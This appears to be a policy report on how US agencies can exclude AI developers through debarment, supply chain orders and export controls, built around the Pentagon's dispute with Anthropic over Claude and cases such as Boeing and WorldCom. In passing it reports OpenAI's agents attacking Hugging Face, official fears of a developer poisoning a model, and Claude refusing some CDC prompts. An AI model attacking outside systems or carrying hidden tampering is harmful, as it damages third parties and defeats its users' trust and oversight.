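A supplier excluded by a supply chain order will also find it harder to regain eligibility than a debarred one. Debarment ends on a known date, and a company can seek to end it sooner by showing that it has reformed. A company under a supply chain order has to persuade the officials who judged it a risk that it no longer is one.

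### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Defense Department later cleared the company for Top Secret work after an 18-month review. Lin found it undisputed that the usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire on it without a human decision.

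In the fall of 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

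Hegseth saw this as a private company claiming a veto over military operations. On January 9, 2026, he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

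### The designations and the Pentagon's reasons

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal decision followed on March 3 under both section 3252 and section 4713, and Anthropic received letters about it the next day. The department's chief information officer then gave staff up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

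The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, that it had criticized the department in the press during private talks, and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing operation.

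Michael's complaint about approving operations has some support, because Anthropic had said in December that the department would need to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

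The evidence did not support the claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle. The company showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The government offered no evidence against this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

The Pentagon also continued to deal with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The government could reply that a product can be valuable and still be risky to depend on, but that reply would be more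 convincing if the department had not accused Anthropic of being a potential saboteur.

### The injunction, the refused stay and Judge Lin's judgment

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit could hear its challenge to the section 4713 decision. Judge Lin in San Francisco heard the rest of the challenge, and on March 26 she blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. Her injunction still allowed the department to use ordinary lawful means to stop buying Claude. Agencies then reportedly let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

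On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 decision while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The National Review article correctly objected that the court had not endorsed Hegseth's action, since the judges had not yet decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

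On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The limits on Claude had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

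The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly, but Lin did not accept this. In a filing that summer, the department had said it feared Anthropic might alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation even by agreeing to the department's terms.

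Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, because a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary plotting covert sabotage. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The department's regulation called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. The notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures. Lin refused to treat these procedural faults as harmless, since better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

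Lin also found a violation of due process, because an American company with a large federal business was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion unless the government could show real urgency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which had required the government to give the lidar maker Hesai notice before labeling it a "Chinese military company". With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models, which might have defeated Michael's main argument before Hegseth signed anything.

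Lin's reasoning is weaker where she cited the rule against subcontracts with excluded companies as an example of a less intrusive measure. That rule would have applied only if an official had first moved to suspend or debar Anthropic. Even then, it would not have given the department a simple way to get Claude out of its contractors' systems.

### The D.C. Circuit's 2-1 ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample evidence of a risk that the statute covers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

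The most important part of the ruling is its reading of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the statute was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority used a dictionary definition, to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, which does not require a bad motive. It read "deny" as declining to allow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that openly limits what its product will do can be a supply chain risk.

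Katsas rejected the free speech claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He excused faults in the department's procedure as harmless error, meaning they didn't change the result. He also found no violation of due process, because the department had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then let it contest the decision.

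Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. She also warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department thought unreasonable would be certain to "manipulate" the product.

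Henderson's reading is the better one. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and a general phrase in that position usually takes its meaning from the specific items before it. Software licenses also routinely limit what customers may do, and Congress is unlikely to have meant an agency to treat a disagreement over license terms in the same way as an enemy's hidden code. Katsas's reading has some support in the text, because Congress attached "maliciously" to adding unwanted functions but not to manipulating a product.

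The two courts' disagreement goes beyond the difference between their statutes. Both could be right about the definition of risk, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, but they cannot easily both be right about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing criticism, while Katsas thought he was responding to the refusal of a contract term. Lin's account explains more of the evidence, particularly the public announcements that came before the formal decision. Katsas's account better explains why Hegseth acted just after the deadline for accepting the term.

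### Defenders, critics and the request for a rehearing

At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust. She said there was a real prospect that Anthropic would add new limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit, makes a similar argument. He argues that a supplier is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but that the military faces serious uncertainty if the maker of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that courts should be able to review national security decisions, but thought she gave this uncertainty too little weight.

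This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin accepted the department could do, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk. The best argument for the label is that the department also needed to stop contractors from building Claude into military systems, but Michael did not mention that problem in his memorandum.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the court's ruling has turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA has an interest in the outcome because the same power could be used against its members. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. The decision may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department,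 according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

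The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's judgment gives the judges another reason to take the case. The department's exclusion of Claude under section 4713 stands unless the court agrees to a rehearing.

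### Could a supply chain order reach a safety lapse?

Section 4713 deals with what a person may do to a product in government systems. The main danger from Marlow's skipped test is that somebody could use the model to make a biological weapon, and that would not make the Army's planning software fail or leak. Even on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, skipping a test is not manipulation, because a developer that neglects to check its model is not skillfully controlling it.

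A lapse in security would fit the statute much better. Suppose Marlow had promised to protect its model against theft and tampering but guarded it poorly. A foreign intelligence service might alter the model before Marlow delivered it to an agency. The statute covers sabotage by "any person", so the official would not have to suspect Marlow of sabotage. The weak security would be enough, and the broken promise would matter only as evidence of it.

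The outcome is harder to predict if a model behaves dangerously on its own. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an agency might reasonably worry about running similar agents on its network. But a model is not a "person" in law, and a developer does not skillfully arrange behavior that it failed to foresee. Some judges might still be sympathetic to the agency. Axios reported that Katsas pressed Anthropic's lawyer on the Pentagon's concern that Claude was unpredictable. But every frontier model is unpredictable to some extent, so the official would need to explain why this developer's model was worse. The government never did so for Claude, and it conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'.

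The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could even count against a developer that keeps its safety promises. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A developer may well have promised in its framework that its model will refuse dangerous requests about biology. If the developer's motive is irrelevant, an agency could treat those refusals as a supply chain risk, while a rival without the safeguard would avoid this treatment.

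To exclude a developer, the agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would work. Anthropic and the CDC largely resolved their problem by changing how the CDC used the model. But a developer that wants military business now has some reason to promise fewer safeguards, or to build a version without them.

A supply chain order would also be a poor sanction where it applied. The official could not openly say it was penalizing a broken promise, because the statute allows exclusion only to reduce supply chain risk. If emails or public statements revealed that purpose, the developer would argue that the security rationale was a pretext, as Anthropic successfully did in California. An agency worried about an unsafe model can usually stop using it or write the missing test into the next contract.

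### Export controls as another fast power

The government has used an even more forceful power against Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were available again on July 1.

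This action took the models away from private customers too, whereas exclusion stops only sales to the government. A developer also has fewer ways to challenge an export control, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary statute on court review of agencies. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would suit a lapse that let a dangerous model reach foreign adversaries. A developer's broken promise to run a test would matter only if it affected that danger. Because the controls can also block private sales, an official who used them mainly to enforce a safety framework would impose a far heavier penalty than debarment, without having to prove misconduct.

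## Sanctioning a company the government cannot do without

Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply the military made sense only if Claude was hard to replace. An official considering debarment would face the same difficulty with any developer if agencies relied on its model, because excluding the developer might hurt the government more than the company. Procurement lawyers were arguing about this problem long before agencies bought AI.

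### The "too big to debar" argument

*FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011) argues that the federal government depends so heavily on a few large contractors that officials will not exclude them. The paper also argues that fines under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials, have become a cost of doing business, and that only the threat of losing federal contracts would deter a large company. But by one watchdog group's count, agencies excluded only one of the 43 largest contractors between 1990 and 2002, for five days.

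Their main example is BAE Systems, a British arms maker that pleaded guilty in March 2010 to making false statements and paid a fine of about $400 million. They say it won more than $6 billion in federal contracts within a year. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because the $6 billion covers a fiscal year that began five months before the plea, and the Justice Department said that none of the conduct in the plea involved BAE's American subsidiary.

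Stevenson and Wagoner also claim that prosecutors protected BAE from debarment by charging it with false statements instead of an FCPA offense. This is wrong for federal contracts, because a conviction for making false statements is itself a ground for debarment. The choice of charge did matter in Europe, where a corruption conviction led to mandatory exclusion.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, objected in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that the article she was answering treats debarment as a punishment, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids. If debarment exists only to protect the government, officials have no reason to exclude a company that has reformed, whatever its size. She added that large contractors perform critical functions and employ thousands of innocent people.

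Tillipman is right about the law. But her point about critical functions partly supports the other side, because a small company that misbehaves can't ask for leniency on the ground that the government needs it. There is also a simpler objection to using debarment as a deterrent. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015) explains that Stevenson and Wagoner want debarment to magnify a penalty they consider too low. A larger fine could do that without depriving an agency of its supplier.

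### The exception for compelling reasons

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency can still give new business to an excluded company if the agency head or a designee states compelling reasons in writing. The regulation does not define "compelling", but the Defense Department's supplement has traditionally given examples, such as urgency or the lack of another supplier. Each exception covers only the agency that makes it and does not apply to most statutory debarments. For example, only the President can waive a bar under the Clean Water Act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

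Agencies seldom make exceptions. GAO's *Federal Procurement* (2005) found that six agencies, which together debarred 590 parties in fiscal 2004, had made exceptions for only five excluded parties. GAO's *Suspension and Debarment* (2012) counted 14 exceptions over three years in four parts of the Defense Department, which started action against 915 contractors in that time. The law required them to report the exceptions to GSA, but they reported none until GAO raised the matter.

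Most excluded companies are presumably easy to replace, but Boeing and WorldCom were not, and agencies made at least ten exceptions for the two companies.

In 2003 an Air Force inquiry found that Boeing had possessed thousands of pages of confidential documents belonging to its rival Lockheed Martin during a 1998 competition to launch satellites. On July 24 the Air Force suspended the three units that made up Boeing's rocket business, along with three former employees, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*. It moved seven launches worth $1 billion to Lockheed Martin, as Ray reported in *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* (2003).

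The Air Force expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it made two exceptions within ten weeks. The first extended a contract for the rocket that launched GPS satellites. The second gave Boeing the launch of a spy satellite that had to go up from the West Coast, where Lockheed Martin had no launch pad, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). After a third exception, Boeing had received more than $100 million in launch contracts while suspended, according to *Suspension and debarment* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that often criticizes contractors.

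The suspension ended in March 2005 after 20 months, the longest for any major defense contractor, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, cited Boeing's reforms. He also said it was "imperative that we have two proven launch systems" (FlightGlobal, *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*).

WorldCom, a telephone company later renamed MCI, announced in June 2002 that it had overstated its earnings by nearly $4 billion, a figure that eventually reached $11 billion. GSA did not propose to debar the company until July 31, 2003. GAO's *GSA Actions Leading to Proposed Debarment of WorldCom* (2004) records that outside auditors had found ten material weaknesses in the company's internal controls and that its new ethics program had only just begun. The fraud did not involve government contracts,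 so GSA relied on the residual ground. This makes WorldCom a useful precedent for debarring an AI developer that misled the public about its safety work.

Over the next three months, agencies made exceptions for at least seven WorldCom contracts worth more than $100 million, as Witte reported in *Federal Ban Doesn't Hurt WorldCom Much* (2003). The agency that manages the Defense Department's communications made five of them, warning in one case of "great harm to the national security". The Social Security Administration said that without WorldCom, about 250,000 calls a day would have gone unanswered until it switched to another company. The Armed Forces Retirement Home worried whether its residents could stay in touch with their families.

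GSA dropped the proposed debarment of MCI on January 7, 2004, three days before its long-distance contract with the company came up for renewal. MCI accepted three years of monitoring. It had sold almost $397 million of services through the contract in the previous fiscal year, and GSA estimated that moving agencies to another supplier would cost $100 million to $200 million. David Drabkin, GSA's head of acquisition policy, said these costs had not affected the decision, according to Government Executive's *Government lifts proposed ban on MCI contracts* (2004). He pointed to MCI's new ethics program and better controls.

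The timing makes Drabkin's denial hard to accept completely. In *GSA's Deal with WorldCom*, POGO's director, Danielle Brian, said that the few suspensions of major companies typically end just in time for a large contract. Boeing's case fits her description too, since the Air Force planned to award 18 to 24 launches the year after it lifted the suspension. But both companies had made real changes by then, and an official who believed in those changes would want to finish the case before a big competition.

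### IBM, BP and Siemens

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended IBM on March 27, 2008, because it suspected that IBM employees had improperly obtained information from an EPA employee while bidding for an EPA contract. The suspension applied across the government, but it ended after eight days, when IBM signed an interim agreement. That left little time for agencies to need exceptions or for IBM to lose business.

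BP's exclusion lasted much longer, from November 2012, when the EPA suspended it, to March 2014, when it agreed to five years of ethics and safety obligations with an independent auditor and was reinstated. BP kept its existing federal contracts and oil leases during the suspension. Within a week of reinstatement, it was the high bidder on about two dozen new leases in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's guilty plea under the Clean Water Act also brought a separate statutory bar on the facility where the violation occurred.

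Siemens avoided exclusion altogether. In December 2008 the German engineering company pleaded guilty over bribery around the world and paid American authorities roughly $800 million. Prosecutors charged it with accounting offenses and wrote in their sentencing memorandum that they had considered the risk of debarment, as Stevenson and Wagoner point out. The Defense Logistics Agency then formally found Siemens to be a responsible contractor. By that time Siemens had replaced most of its senior management and cooperated extensively with investigators. Tillipman would recommend this treatment for a company that had reformed, but Stevenson and Wagoner would also predict it from Siemens's size.

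The cases suggest that agencies can exclude a big company. The Air Force excluded Boeing's rocket business for 20 months, although Boeing had only one rival. It could do so because it excluded only that business and made exceptions whenever it had no alternative. The government's dependence seems to have affected how much business each company lost more than whether officials acted at all.

### How replaceable is a frontier AI developer?

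In some ways an AI developer is easier to replace than Boeing was. The Defense Department signed agreements with four developers in 2025, so excluding one would leave three, though those three would not be equally good at every task. An agency that buys through a cloud company may be able to choose another developer's model from the same catalogue. Developers also release new models every few months and retire old ones, so a careful agency already has to retest its software regularly.

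Switching models is harder when an agency has built one into its work. Staff would have to rewrite instructions, repeat their tests and learn how the new model tends to fail. This would take much more work for AI agents that write code or plan military operations than for a chatbot that drafts letters. If one developer were clearly ahead in an ability that an agency badly needed, such as finding flaws in software, the agency would be in the Air Force's position and would probably make an exception.

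Access to classified networks is the closest equivalent to the West Coast launch pad. The review that cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work took 18 months. If no rival had completed a similar review, agencies could need exceptions for the first half of a three-year debarment while one went through it.

The removal of Claude in 2026 is inconclusive evidence of how long a replacement takes. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline suggests that officials thought they could replace it in about six months, but a court blocked part of the exclusion within weeks. Judge Lin, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, noted that the Pentagon also kept pursuing work with Anthropic. The episode is better evidence of how much officials wanted the model.

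The effect of debarment also depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from the government. BAE earned 95 percent of its revenue from defense-related contracts in 2009. WorldCom earned only about 6 percent, or $1 billion, from the public sector, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WorldCom Ban Seen as a Boost for Its Rivals*. A frontier developer with mostly private customers is more like WorldCom and might survive debarment comfortably if those customers stayed. But Jerry Edgerton, who ran WorldCom's government business, thought an earlier ban could have led large commercial customers to cancel too.

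The government can reduce its dependence before any misconduct occurs. Stevenson and Wagoner recommend using a wider range of contractors, and the Air Force belatedly did something similar when it agreed to help Lockheed Martin build a $220 million West Coast launch pad. For AI, agencies could put several developers through classified review and avoid software that works with only one model. They should do this before they debar anyone. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that replacing WorldCom's infrastructure might be unrealistic unless the ban lasted as long as three years, and a rival AI developer might also be reluctant to invest for a customer that could soon return to its old supplier.

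### Measures short of full exclusion

An official can exclude part of a company when the government depends on it too much to exclude the whole. For example, the Air Force stopped Boeing from selling rockets while other agencies and commands kept buying its aircraft.

A company that sells only AI has no separate business to exclude, so the official would have to bar a single model. The developer could then release a slightly different model under a new name. The Air Force guarded against a similar move by saying that Boeing's suspension would still apply to the three units after any reorganization. An order against an AI model should cover its successors until the developer has run the missing tests. Even that order would be too narrow if the lapse came from a release process the company used for all its models.

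A short suspension pressures a company to negotiate. IBM signed an agreement within eight days, and a large AI developer would also want to end the bad publicity quickly. But eight days is too short to tell whether a company has reformed, so the official would have to rely on its promises. A suspension whose real purpose was to extract concessions would also look like punishment, particularly if the official lifted it before anything had changed. The company may also refuse to settle, a possibility the Air Force should have considered when it predicted that Boeing's suspension would last two or three months.

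An agency can keep buying a company's product while a monitor, paid for by the company, checks on its conduct. As part of Boeing's reinstatement, a retired general, George Babbitt, reported to the Air Force on whether the company was carrying out its reforms. Boeing also repaid the $1.9 million that the Air Force had spent reviewing the matter. Such appointments can be lucrative for former officials. Of 13 monitors in Foreign Corrupt Practices Act cases, seven had worked at the Justice Department, and one federal judge expressed outrage that a monitor could earn $50 million.

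A monitor also has little influence over a company that knows the government will never debar it. Witte quotes William Weisberg, a contracts lawyer, who conceded that the government had little protection if WorldCom failed to reform. The Air Force's threat against Boeing was more credible, because it could reinstate the suspension and by then had a stronger second supplier.

An agency could instead stop placing new orders and let its existing services run. This avoids a sudden loss of service, and an agency managing only its own contracts needs no finding that the company is dishonest. If officials told every agency to do the same, the company could complain of de facto debarment. WorldCom's case suggests that even a freeze on new orders can soon become hard for agencies to sustain, since six of the seven exceptions were for extending existing contracts or adding orders to them. A freeze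 on orders would also leave the untested AI model in use. It would make more sense to freeze new uses of the model, such as giving it access to weapons planning, until the developer had completed the tests.

The government can exclude individuals early and with almost no loss to itself. GSA suspended two former WorldCom officials in November 2002, eight months before it proposed to debar the company. But excluding individuals protects the government very little if they have already left the company, as they had at both WorldCom and Boeing. Excluding a current executive who knowingly hid a missing safety test would be more useful, because the developer would find it harder to keep that person in charge of its federal work. But if the executive had acted under pressure from the founder to release the model quickly, the next person in the job would face the same pressure.

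## How often exclusion is used and whether it deters

Agencies mostly exclude individuals and small firms, so Boeing and WorldCom were unusual targets. Agencies also take about half as many exclusion actions as they did in 2014. A large AI developer deciding whether to keep a safety promise would have little reason to expect exclusion, and the federal contracts it could lose are small compared with its other income. The prospect of also losing private customers might deter it, but there is little evidence on deterrence.

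### Two ways of counting

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC) reports agencies' suspension and debarment actions to Congress. Its report for fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023, came out on December 31, 2024. As of July 2026, it was still the latest report listed in ISDC's *Reporting*.

| Fiscal year | What the figures count | Suspensions | Proposed debarments | Debarments | Total |
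|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Actions by 24 large agencies | 480 | 1,542 | 1,334 | 3,356 |
| 2019 | Actions by 24 large agencies | 722 | 1,437 | 1,199 | 3,358 |
| 2020 | Actions by 24 large agencies | 415 | 1,317 | 1,256 | 2,988 |
| 2023 | Actions by 24 large agencies | 423 | 1,165 | 1,009 | 2,597 |
| 2024 | Excluded parties, selected agencies | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 415 |
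| 2025 | Excluded parties, selected agencies | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 258 |

The first four rows are the committee's figures. The 2018 figure comes from the law firm Bradley's *Suspension & Debarment Annual Report* (2019), the 2019 figure from another Bradley summary, and the 2020 and 2023 figures from two editions of the ISDC's *Section 873 Report to Congress*. According to Law360, the committee described a dip in 2021 and a rebound in 2022. The rebound was modest, since the committee reported a 3 percent rise in 2023, which implies a total of about 2,520 in 2022.

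The decline is steeper over a longer period. POGO's *Suspension and Debarment by Numbers* reports 5,179 actions from 27 agencies in fiscal 2014. Inside Government Contracts' *Five Takeaways from the Annual Report on Suspension Debarment* (2019) reports that the total had fallen to 3,640 by 2017. More than half of the decline therefore came before the pandemic disrupted courts and offices.

The last two rows come from SAM.gov, the public exclusion list. David Robbins, a lawyer at Jenner & Block and a former acting debarring official for the Air Force, makes his own count each year because the committee publishes so late. Robbins and Nguyen's *Suspension And Debarment: FY 2025 By The Numbers* (2025), the latest count, reports 258 exclusions, the fewest in the ten years he has been counting, and calls this level of activity "shockingly low".

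The two sources differ mainly in what they count. If an agency suspends a company, proposes to debar it and then debars it in one year, the committee counts three actions and Robbins counts one excluded party. He also removes duplicate names and covers only agencies that matter to contractors. He has always left out the Department of Homeland Security because he considers its data noisy, although it took 26 percent of the actions the committee counted in 2023.

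That omission probably explains part of the disagreement between the two counts for fiscal 2023. Robbins found that exclusions had halved, which he said he could not explain, while the committee's total rose. The committee noted that one agency, which it did not name, had increased its proposed debarments and its debarments by more than 150 each. This was almost certainly Homeland Security. Without those 300 extra actions, the committee's total would have fallen by about 9 percent, which is still a much smaller drop than Robbins found.

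### Who gets excluded, and by whom

Robbins wrote in his count for fiscal 2024 that small American firms are excluded "far, far more frequently" than large ones. He generally treats a firm as small if it has fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million, and he concedes that sorting them takes some guesswork. There are many more small firms to exclude, and large ones can afford compliance staff and lawyers who approach officials early, so his figures do not prove that officials favor large companies.

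The number of excluded firms can overstate how many separate businesses were sanctioned. Of the 62 firms that the Navy excluded in fiscal 2023, 48 belonged to the Glenn Marine group, which was at the center of the "Fat Leonard" bribery scandal.

Many exclusions are of individuals, and a drop in these accounts for most of the 18 percent fall that Robbins found in fiscal 2024. The ISDC defends excluding individuals by arguing that a company can only misbehave through its people. It adds that courts had already convicted a significant portion of those whom agencies moved to debar. An AI developer accused of skipping a test, with no conviction or court ruling, would be very different from the people and firms that debarring officials usually deal with.

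Agencies vary enormously in how often they act. These are the ISDC's figures for a few of them in fiscal 2023:

| Agency | Referrals received | Pre-notice letters | Suspensions | Proposed debarments | Debarments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 435 | 4 | 2 | 364 | 315 |
| Defense (all parts) | 690 | 55 | 96 | 283 | 211 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 209 | 8 | 83 | 117 | 73 |
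| General Services Administration | 10 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 16 |
| Energy | 27 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Commerce | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Social Security Administration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GAO found similar unevenness in 2011, when it reviewed ten agencies. The four with active programs had dedicated staff, detailed guidance and a working system for referring cases. The other six lacked these and had excluded few parties or none. GAO's explanation still seems right, but these conditions may have weakened since. In its report for 2021 and 2022, the committee said "competing demands for unrelated duties and roles" had held down the number of actions, as Law360 noted.

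The lead agency for an AI developer would probably be the Defense Department, which is a large customer and one of the agencies that use exclusion most often. A developer that sold mainly through GSA's schedules would face an office that suspended nobody in 2023.

Debarring officials rely heavily on referrals because they do not conduct investigations. In fiscal 2023 they received 2,018 referrals and declined only 56. The committee does not count a case as declined if the official puts it on hold to wait for more evidence, so the low number of declined cases does not mean that referral almost always leads to exclusion. A case about a disputed AI evaluation could easily be put on hold.

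Members of the public can also refer a case if they can substantiate it. A watchdog group that had documented a developer's missing test could write directly to the debarring official instead of asking OMB to act, as the groups opposed to Grok did.

New kinds of cases can become common quickly. Agencies reported 13 actions over pandemic fraud in fiscal 2021 and 2022 combined, and more than 230 in 2023. But investigators had worked on pandemic fraud for years and understood it well, while few would know what to look for in a developer's test records.

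The 2023 figures also weaken the claim that officials increasingly prefer to talk to companies before acting against them. Pre-notice letters fell by about 40 percent that year, to 97. Administrative agreements fell to 47, more than 70 percent below their 2021 peak. The committee attributes this partly to companies approaching officials less often. Only 37 potential targets did so before receiving a notice, about 42 percent fewer than the year before. A large AI developer with good lawyers would presumably approach an official before receiving a notice.

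### The mass suspensions of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025 the Small Business Administration (SBA) suspended 6,900 Minnesota borrowers it suspected of fraud. They had received 7,900 pandemic loans worth about $400 million, according to CBS News' *SBA suspends thousands of pandemic-era loan borrowers approved by Minnesota*. This one announcement covered sixteen times as many suspensions as the 24 large agencies reported for all of fiscal 2023.

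Much larger ones followed. In February 2026 the agency suspended 111,620 borrowers in California (SBA, 2026). By September the number nationwide had reached nearly 870,000, according to IANS's *US suspends 870,000 borrowers over suspected fraud* (2026).

McAdams and colleagues note that the Minnesota suspensions used the rules for grants and loans, not the FAR, though suspended borrowers also lose access to contracts. Under those rules, the official must have adequate evidence and find that suspension is necessary to protect the public interest (Holland & Knight, 2026). It is hard to see how anyone could have examined the circumstances of hundreds of thousands of borrowers individually.

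These cases involve suspected loan fraud, so they reveal little about how officials would treat a contractor that broke a safety promise. If the committee includes them in its fiscal 2026 figures, the total could be hundreds of times higher than in 2023 without any change in how agencies treat contractors.

They do show that an administration can use exclusion on a huge scale when it wants to. Robbins and Nguyen had already noticed a more political use of the power in October 2025, when the SBA suspended a contractor, ATI Government Solutions, and its administrator used the announcement to attack a contracting program for disadvantaged businesses. A developer, particularly one that has fallen out with the administration, can't count on the low numbers of recent years continuing.

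### What is known about deterrence

Exclusion gives a company a financial reason to avoid misconduct if the chance of being excluded for it, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain from the misconduct. Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide's *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to bribery and collusion in procurement, and also considers what happens to competition when a supplier drops out of the market. The concern about competition also applies to frontier AI, which has few suppliers.

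A model can show when exclusion should deter contractors, but not whether it does. The exclusion statistics do not settle the question either, because a low number could mean that contractors are behaving well, perhaps because they fear exclusion, or that officials have stopped looking. Robbins has suggested both explanations, and observed in 2023 that neither GAO nor the inspectors general had recently reviewed whether the system was effective.

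Comparing a company's record before and after exclusion would not help much in measuring deterrence. Its income from federal contracts should fall during the exclusion because it cannot win new ones, and it will have fewer chances to cheat on them. Deterrence would show up in the companies that never got into trouble, so a researcher would need to compare similar companies that faced different risks of exclusion. This might be possible because some agencies exclude companies more often than others, though a company that supplies Homeland Security probably sells different things from one that supplies the Commerce Department.

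The World Bank also publishes a list of debarred suppliers, which cannot win contracts on projects it finances. Research on this list has the same difficulty separating deterrence from the direct effect of the ban. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI, because a construction company that depends on development projects has much more to lose from a ban than a frontier developer does.

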